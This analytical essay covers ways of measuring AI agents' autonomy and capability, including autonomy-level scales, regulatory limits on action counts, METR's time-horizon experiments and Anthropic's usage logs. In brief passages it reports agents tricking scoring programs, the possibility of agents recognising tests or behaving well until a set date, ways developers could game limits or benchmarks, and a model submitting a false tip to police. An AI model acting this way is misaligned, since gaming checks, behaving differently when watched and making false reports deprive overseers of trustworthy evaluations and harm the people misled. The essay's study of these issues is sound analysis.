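Performance ratings also distinguish narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones, which have to reach their level on most non-physical tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", and the chess program Stockfish as narrow but superhuman. Yet their example of a level 3 collaborator is a chess program that helps a person train, so a program can be at the top of the performance scale and in the middle of the autonomy scale.

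Morris and colleagues argue that better performance "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that people still choose which level to use. A developer could build an AGI and decide not to let it work alone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under that definition, a system that outperformed everyone but had to ask permission might not count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits Morris and colleagues with making the role of autonomy explicit, but finds the link they draw between percentiles and levels underspecified. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, so two people could still disagree about a system's performance level.

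### What the user still has to do

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent working at all five levels with the same model and tools. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
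|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps with searches, summaries and code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval |
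| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Companies have begun using these levels to assess risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each would cover a specific model, set of tools and setting, so giving the agent access to a new database could invalidate its certificate.

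The difference between two levels may be tiny, however. Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that passes a test of this ability and a level 4 agent that fails only because it needs one approval. If any user would give that approval, the two agents are about equally dangerous.

The scales also differ on whether a level 5 agent can ask people for help. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask as an ability that general systems need, and their level 5 agent still consults people when it should. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has no way to consult them. An agent that learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge and started asking good questions would become more capable but move down Feng and colleagues' scale. According to *Defining AI Agents*, no fully autonomous AI agent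 is in operation yet, so this difference is mostly theoretical for now.

### Profiles of several properties

A single level of autonomy leaves out important differences between agents. A financial adviser that recommends trades and one that makes trades worth millions of dollars could both work for hours without supervision, but only the second can directly lose the money. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore rates agents on four properties, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so limited control over physical equipment rates as high as complete control over a simulation. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals an agent can balance and put in order, and generality is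 the range of tasks it can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can write programs and control a web browser. The profile describes a system in a particular setting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools can change it greatly even if the underlying model stays the same.

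Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, discuss agency rather than autonomy. In their account, a system has more agency if it can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world without a person in between, acts as if it pursues an objective, and makes long-term plans. In a literature review, a search engine has little agency compared with a system that needs only the topic, because the search engine's user has to choose the queries and read the papers.

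Autonomy corresponds mostly to the second feature, affecting the world directly. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which are highly autonomous but lack agency because they carry out fixed movements with fixed results. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalog of agents, uses the four features to decide which systems to include. The features work well for that purpose, but Chan and colleagues offer no formula for combining them into an amount of agency.

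### Limiting the number of actions

It takes judgment to assign a level, but anyone can count actions. Osogami proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person becomes involved. In the simplest version, the limit rises by one action at a time:

if all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk, sequences of T actions have low risk

Regulators could then let the agent take T actions on its own. Before the limit can rise to T + 1, evidence has to show that sequences of T actions are also very low-risk. Unlike mathematical induction, the argument can't be repeated without new evidence, because its conclusion ("low" risk) is weaker than its premise ("very low" risk). Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences.

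That evidence would be hard to get. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10^13 possible ten-action sequences, so testers could try only a small sample. If a million representative runs caused no catastrophe, testers could be 95% confident that the risk was below about three in a million per run. Over a billion later runs, a risk of that size would mean about 3,000 catastrophes. The test runs also may not be representative. Osogami warns that an agent could recognize a test or behave well until a certain date.

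Raising the limit one action at a time would also be very slow. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 990 rounds, or more than 80 years at one round a month. Osogami intends to slow the growth of autonomy, but perhaps not that much. The same paper's example for training compute allows a tenfold step, from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the limit on actions each time would take only seven rounds, but each round would depend more heavily on the assumption that somewhat longer sequences are about as safe.

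A bigger difficulty is that an action has no fixed size. An agent may need 30 clicks and keystrokes to book a flight through a website, but only one command if it has direct access to the airline's booking system. Running a program counts as one action whether the program prints a line of text or emails ten thousand customers. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real outside effects, which would at least exclude the individual tokens of a model's reasoning. But developers would still define the actions, so they could get around a limit by bundling many steps into one.

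Short sequences of actions, such as one very large trade, can also do serious harm. Osogami accepts this and would keep dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, off the permitted list. Osogami thinks an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too varied for anyone to make sure each one is safe. This answer is consistent, but it seems to rule out most coding agents, which can run almost any command. Safety would therefore depend largely on the list of permitted actions. The limit on length makes more sense as protection against a different danger, that many harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful.

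Osogami would count all the actions of agents that work together as one connected graph, so that ten agents couldn't evade a limit of 100 actions by taking 100 each. There is no solution yet for agents that cooperate by accident, either here or in counting inference compute.

The number of actions isn't a measure of capability, and Osogami doesn't propose it as one. If one agent needs 400 actions for a job that another finishes in 40, the first has worked alone for longer but is probably the worse agent.

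### Four systems on two scales

Four cases show how far autonomy and capability can diverge. The first is a thermostat, and the second is a script that copies a company's files every night. The third is an AI model, assumed to perform at the expert level on most tasks, that must ask before each step. The fourth is the same model with permission to work alone and report when it finishes. The table lists their performance on Morris and colleagues' scale and their autonomy on Sheridan and Verplank's.

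| System | Performance (0 to 5) | Autonomy (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 8 |
| Nightly script | 0 | 8 |
| Strong model that must ask | 3 | 5 |
| Same model left alone | 3 | 7 |

The exact ratings are debatable. The thermostat, for instance, gets an 8 because people see what it is doing only if they look. But under any reasonable ratings, the two simplest systems would be near the top for autonomy and at the bottom for performance. The last two systems are equally capable and differ in autonomy only because somebody changed a setting.

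On the scale in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system can also score higher for autonomy than one at a higher overall level. Fixed scripts score at least 0.95 out of 1 for autonomy on the procedures they were written for, but they are at the lowest of five overall levels because they fail when conditions change slightly. Agents based on language models are one level higher and need an autonomy score of only 0.5.

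One objection is that a thermostat isn't really autonomous. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Chan and colleagues quote, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By this definition, the thermostat and the script rank lowest, which fits most people's intuitions better. But the two versions of the strong model have the same autonomy, because asking permission doesn't affect what a model has learned. The definition brings autonomy closer to capability by leaving out supervision, which most of the other scales are meant to describe.

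The two versions may also get different results despite their equal ability. A careful supervisor could catch the model's mistakes, but Feng and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't understand very complex information may introduce errors.

### Success without help

Autonomy should still be informative about capability when every system is given the same tasks and must meet the same success rate. The thermostat scores well because its task is so easy, but a system must be capable of a difficult task to complete it alone.

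Feng and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which they call an assisted evaluation. The testers choose a required success rate and first let the agent work alone. If it reaches that rate on every task, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a helper gives only approvals in the next round, then advice, and then increasing help until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed.

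Suppose the required success rate is 90%. One agent succeeds 60% of the time alone, 80% with approvals and 92% with advice, so it is at level 3. Another succeeds 91% of the time alone, so it is at level 5 and clearly more capable on these tasks. However, if the testers required only 60%, both would be at level 5. An agent's level also depends on who helps it, because an expert's advice could raise its success rate to the required threshold when a beginner's could not.

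In this test, succeeding alone is strong evidence that an agent is capable, but needing approval is only weak evidence that it isn't, because its developers may have built it to ask. This matches Morris and colleagues' view that capability makes autonomy possible without requiring it.

The reply therefore succeeds, but it changes what the test measures. Once testers fix the tasks and the success rate, they are measuring capability by the amount of help the system needs. Experiments on the length of task an agent can complete leave out the helper altogether.

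### Independence at work

A person's independence is also a poor guide to their ability. The chief executive of a large company usually needs the board's approval for a major acquisition, while a self-employed window cleaner can work all year without asking anyone's permission. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the executive would be at level 4, with the board as approver, and the window cleaner would be at level 5. The executive has less independence in this sense because the decisions are bigger and the money belongs to other people.

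Economists study delegation with principal-agent theory, which Chan and colleagues also apply to AI. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may have different aims. How much freedom the principal allows depends partly on the agent's skill, but also on how well their aims match, how easily the principal can check the work, and how much harm a mistake would do. A new surgeon may work under supervision until colleagues have seen them do enough operations, even if the first one went perfectly.

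A person usually earns trust over years, whereas a company can give every copy of a model the same permission overnight. Users may also approve an agent's requests out of habit, without checking them carefully. So an AI agent and an employee who both work unsupervised for a day may not be equally able, or even equally trusted.

Morris and colleagues' performance scale avoids part of this problem by comparing systems with people who have the relevant skill. A score at the 90th percentile has a clear meaning if the systems and the people do the same tasks. The autonomy scale from the same paper has no such reference point, and it is unclear what the 90th percentile of human autonomy would be.

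### Averaging levels

Most agents can have different levels of autonomy depending on the task, the circumstances and the team's rules. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns levels according to whether an agent may carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how the team works together.

Such levels are only ranks, so their average depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one agent works at level 1 on half its tasks and at level 5 on the other half, while another always works at level 3. Both average 3, which suggests they are equally autonomous. But if the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order, the first agent would average 8.5 and the second 4. It is safer to report how many tasks an agent does at each level.

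Averaging different properties is no better. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, Waymo's car would average 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.25, putting the car slightly ahead even though it can only drive. They keep the four ratings separate. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) likewise proposes a separate score for each family of abilities, and uses an agent's worst result in each family so that a strong result can't hide a weak one. For autonomy, though, the highest level is often more important than the lowest, because an agent that asks permission for 99 small changes can still do great damage if it makes the hundredth without asking.

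Average levels are most misleading for teams of agents. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so a coordinator at level 5 could direct ten agents that are each at level 1 because they act only on its orders. The team's average level would be about 1.4, which a reader could mistake for close human supervision, even though no person approves anything the team does.

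## Experiments on the length of task an agent can complete

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete without help, measured by the time a person would need for the same task. The testing organization METR gives agents tasks of many different lengths and estimates the length at which an agent would succeed on half of the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Levels of autonomy only rank agents, while time horizons also show how much further one agent gets without help than another.

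The resulting graph is one of the best-known pieces of evidence about AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The graph is good evidence of fast progress on tasks that software can score, but a weak basis for claims about jobs. The number of hours it gives for any recent model is also very uncertain.

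### From tasks to a time horizon

Version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. An agent might have to write a function or train a program that sorts examples into categories. Each task comes with full instructions and a scoring program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

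METR pays people to do most of the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task's length is one hour, which is twice the first time and half the second.

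METR then has each agent try every task several times, usually six or eight, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs because agents sometimes trick the scoring program without doing the task.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but the decline is gradual. METR describes it with a logistic curve, which has a simple formula in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

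log-odds of success = α − β × log2(t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and t is the task's length in minutes of human time. METR fits α and β to each agent's results. A higher α means a higher chance of success at every length, and each doubling of the length lowers the log-odds by β.

Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log2(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, and t is 2^7, or 128 minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, with a logarithm of about 1.39. Then log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 4.7, and t is about 26 minutes. The formula gives this agent's chance of success at any other length too:

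| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 38 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

So the same agent has a horizon of about two hours or less than half an hour, depending on how reliable it has to be. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

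An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving it more attempts would help mainly with the mixed third.

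### Difficulty in human time

METR warns that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI works on it or can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. An agent that completes a task that takes a person an hour gets credit for one hour, whether it finishes in five minutes or five hours.

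A long task also has to be hard to divide among several workers. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people or agents could easily share them out. A better example of a long task is repairing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

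The time horizon therefore measures capability, even though it comes from tests of agents working alone. It does not change when an owner lets an agent run unsupervised for longer.

### Horizons from March 2025 to May 2026

In their first results, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. The time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and models almost always completed the shortest tasks. In announcing the study, METR (2025) suggested that agents often fail more because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any single step. METR added that agents still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

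METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of these horizons in minutes.

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
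| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The new estimates mostly fall within the old intervals, but those for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth rate from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. More than half of the 228 tasks were new or altered, and these changes were enough to make progress look much faster, although the two trends also use slightly different sets of models.

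Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 before. This narrowed the intervals for the best models. For Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR has measured how long people take for only five of the 31 tasks, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

The new tasks soon became inadequate for testing the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the growth rate since 2023, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

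By May, METR had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. It estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result shows that the model is very good at the tasks, but not how much better it is than Opus 4.6. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

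### Week-long tasks and questions of judgment

METR responded on November 20, 2026, with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the first version. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

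This would be a tenfold increase each year. That rate is plausible because version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 46 hours by September, or slightly more than a working week. Progress was also faster than Cotra had expected in January, when she forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

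The models did worse when no program could quickly check their answers. METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people, and to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal, no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. Perhaps a design can be decent work without being worth running, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile in detail. Both report that the models are worse at work that needs judgment than at coding.

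A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check answers, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish, so researchers may never be able to chart progress in judgment as clearly as progress in software.

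A model can have a time horizon of a working week and still be unable to run a research program, and METR's own assessments already separate the two. In November 2026, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence was a test of making a small language model train faster, together with information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

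### Whose time counts

The people METR times know their field but are new to the task. An employee usually also knows the project, its history and what colleagues have already tried. METR accepts that its task times are therefore probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If a repair is rated at two hours but an engineer who knows the code can make it in 30 minutes, an agent that makes the repair saves that engineer at most 30 minutes.

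Comparing agents with newcomers is partly fair, because agents also start without background knowledge. But a company that already employs the experienced engineer will care about the 30 minutes that engineer would take.

For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Alexander Barry of METR calculated in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that about 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

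Errors of this size matter most among the longest tasks. A task may be near the top of the list partly because someone overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their estimates. To measure the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on that number, because the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't explain them.

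METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, which biases the horizons in the other direction, because someone who gave up after five hours would presumably have needed more than five hours to finish. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

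The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that doubled all the human times would also double all the horizons, leaving the ratio between any two of them unchanged. An error would affect the trend only if it varied with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. They would finish the long tasks faster than the people who did the short ones would have, so METR would underestimate growth. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't published.

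### Tidy tasks and other fields

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. They are self-contained and come with complete instructions, and nobody has to persuade a colleague or find out what a client wants. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. For example, code may pass all its automatic tests but be too badly documented to maintain.

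METR agrees with this criticism and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. But making the tasks more realistic is difficult. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains that developers can train their models on anything a program can grade, and that they do a great deal of such training. To write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

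A developer could deliberately inflate its model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks then fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models. One or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon, and a developer could probably get them by training on machine learning and cybersecurity problems.

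About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 are public, and Barry recalculated the models' 50% horizons without them. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry thinks the model is probably just very good at this kind of optimization, which would mean that a real strength in one narrow kind of work added almost five hours to its horizon.

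Horizons also differ between fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other areas, but from different starting points, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. METR found this with questions about videos, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a 2026 study, found only a weak relation across a broad range of labor-market tasks. A single horizon for AI in general therefore has little meaning.

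Critics such as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also point out that AI companies report much shorter horizons on their own work than METR's trend implies. METR responds to all these points by limiting its claim to well-specified software tasks and to people without much context. Most of the exaggeration comes from readers who leave out those conditions.

### How the curve affects the result

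The shape of the curve also affects the horizon, especially for the best models, because few tasks are near the limit of what they can do. In March 2026, METR corrected a software mistake that had penalized steep curves and so made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

While checking the alternatives, Barry also found that improving Opus 4.6's record lowered its score. The model had failed a few very easy tasks. When Barry changed its record so that it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

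This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the best-fitting curve shallower. A shallower curve also declines more slowly among the long tasks, where there is little data to correct it, so it crosses 50% later. In Barry's altered data, the steeper curve nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours, but reduced the 50% horizon by a quarter.

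Barry tried other curves, including some that allow an occasional careless mistake on any task. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it was one of the simplest, and gave every model the same β. These changes are large, but most fall within METR's published intervals. Barry considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, since it often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

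### Equal multiples and unequal gains

All these calculations assume that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. The two statisticians replaced log2(t) with a flexible curve f, which can rise quickly or slowly but never fall:

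log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2(t))

The same curve converts human time into difficulty for an AI for all the models. It is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so on METR's tasks, a job that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes.

A model that can just manage the two-minute tasks needs to improve only a little to manage the half-hour ones. Suppose that tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours have difficulties of 3.0, 3.3 and 5.3, and that a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Nguyen and Fithian found. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 0.3 points of ability. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 2.0 points, nearly seven times as many, although both steps multiply the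 horizon by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller model, in which every task has its own difficulty. The time humans take explains part of that difficulty, the family of similar tasks explains another part, and the rest is particular to the task. The model also accounts for repeated runs giving less new information than independent runs would. In METR's data, an AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

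To test whether the extra complexity was worthwhile, they fitted each model to four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been held out once. Both of their models did better than a straight line with a common β on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from six AI models of roughly GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, but the three methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest AI models.

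The correction therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for the latest figures. It doesn't overturn the exponential growth in horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. None of the statistical models uses release dates, so the growth isn't an artifact of the fit.

Each statistical model also estimates α, the AI's ability on these tasks, without converting it into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the α values from their fuller model to fit METR's graph, the values matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line misjudges the length of task that some AI models can do, but it happens to space the models out much as a direct measure of ability would. METR's horizons are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether GPT-4 could handle a ten-minute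 task.

Nguyen and Fithian set five conditions for a valid measure of this kind and examined two of them. One is that human time predicts difficulty, which it does well on these tasks overall but poorly on those that take between 2 and 30 minutes. The other is that equal differences in human time mean the same thing along the whole scale, which they don't. Nguyen and Fithian assumed the remaining three for the sake of argument: that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe each task's difficulty and each model's ability, and that human time is accurate and has the same meaning for every task. Most other critics reject these assumptions.

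Perhaps the study's most important warning is that the line may not continue beyond about 30 hours, where the data end. The curve could have another flat stretch between a week and a month, and then horizons would soon leap ahead with little gain in ability. Or it could become steeper, and progress would appear to stall. Researchers can check this with METR's new, longer tasks, but a forecast that extends the old line to tasks of several months assumes that neither change will happen.

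### Human time as a unit

The time a person needs for a task has several advantages as a measure of AI capability. It describes what a system can achieve, unlike FLOP, which describes what went into it, and it is a number, which a level of autonomy is not. It covers a much wider range of difficulty than most benchmarks, from a one-second question to a week of programming. It also lets us compare people and machines on the same tasks with much the same instructions, which we can't do with comparisons based on brains or tokens.

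An agent's time horizon is less exact than it sounds, because how long a task takes a person depends on the person. Two careful teams could easily assign the same task lengths that differ by a factor of two or three. Horizons also can't be added together, for the same reason that 1,000 short problems don't make a long one. Two agents with four-hour horizons don't have a joint horizon of eight hours.

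Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, requires a scale on which every unit represents the same improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a good example of the distortion this can cause.

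The objection is strong against calling the growth "exponential", because a horizon that doubles every few months is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a steepening curve on an ordinary one, and neither axis is the true scale of ability. It is weaker against the finding that the best agents could do tasks of a few minutes in 2023 and tasks of several hours in 2025. A manager can use that finding to decide which work to hand over without knowing how much more "capability" the longer tasks require.

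Even then, a horizon doesn't show that an agent is as good as a person who has that much time, because that comparison also requires people's success rates. Suppose four engineers attempt a task and only one succeeds, after ten hours. METR may decide that one success is too few, but if it accepts the time, the task counts as ten hours long. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts has done better than the engineers, who succeeded a quarter of the time. But if all four engineers finish a different ten-hour task, an agent that succeeds at it half the time is much less reliable than they are.

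Outside software, the time a task takes a person is also a worse guide to how hard it is for a machine. Adding up a million numbers by hand would take a person weeks, but a computer does it instantly. Folding a shirt takes a person a few seconds but has long been hard for robots. Nguyen and Fithian think a scale that the public understands would be especially useful in robotics, but suggest that human time may not be the best one.

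## What agents do in real use

METR chooses the tasks for its tests and writes complete instructions for them. In everyday use, people decide which jobs to give an agent, how closely to watch it and whether the result is good enough. AI companies' records of this use are good evidence of how much autonomy agents exercise but weaker evidence of what they can do.

### How long agents run between human turns

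In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of its own logs. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see individual actions but not how they fitted together. Anthropic used Claude to classify much of this activity.

The study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, with little change. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work.

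A long run can also mean that the agent is slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and that customers who pay double can make it another 2.5 times faster. If Fable 5.1 spent all of a 45-minute run writing, Fable 5.2 could finish the same work in about 35 minutes, or about 14 at double the price. Autonomy measured by run length would then fall by more than two thirds, even though the work was the same. Price also affects run length, because a customer who pays by the token has a reason to stop an agent that a customer with a flat subscription would leave running.

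Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. This makes sense, because someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas someone who has let the agent run has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore supervise differently rather than less. (People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start.)

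How long an agent runs also depends on how often it stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A developer could lengthen the runs simply by training the model to ask fewer questions.

About 80% of actions by the other companies' agents seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, though that is still 8,000 in every million actions.

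### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip went to spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

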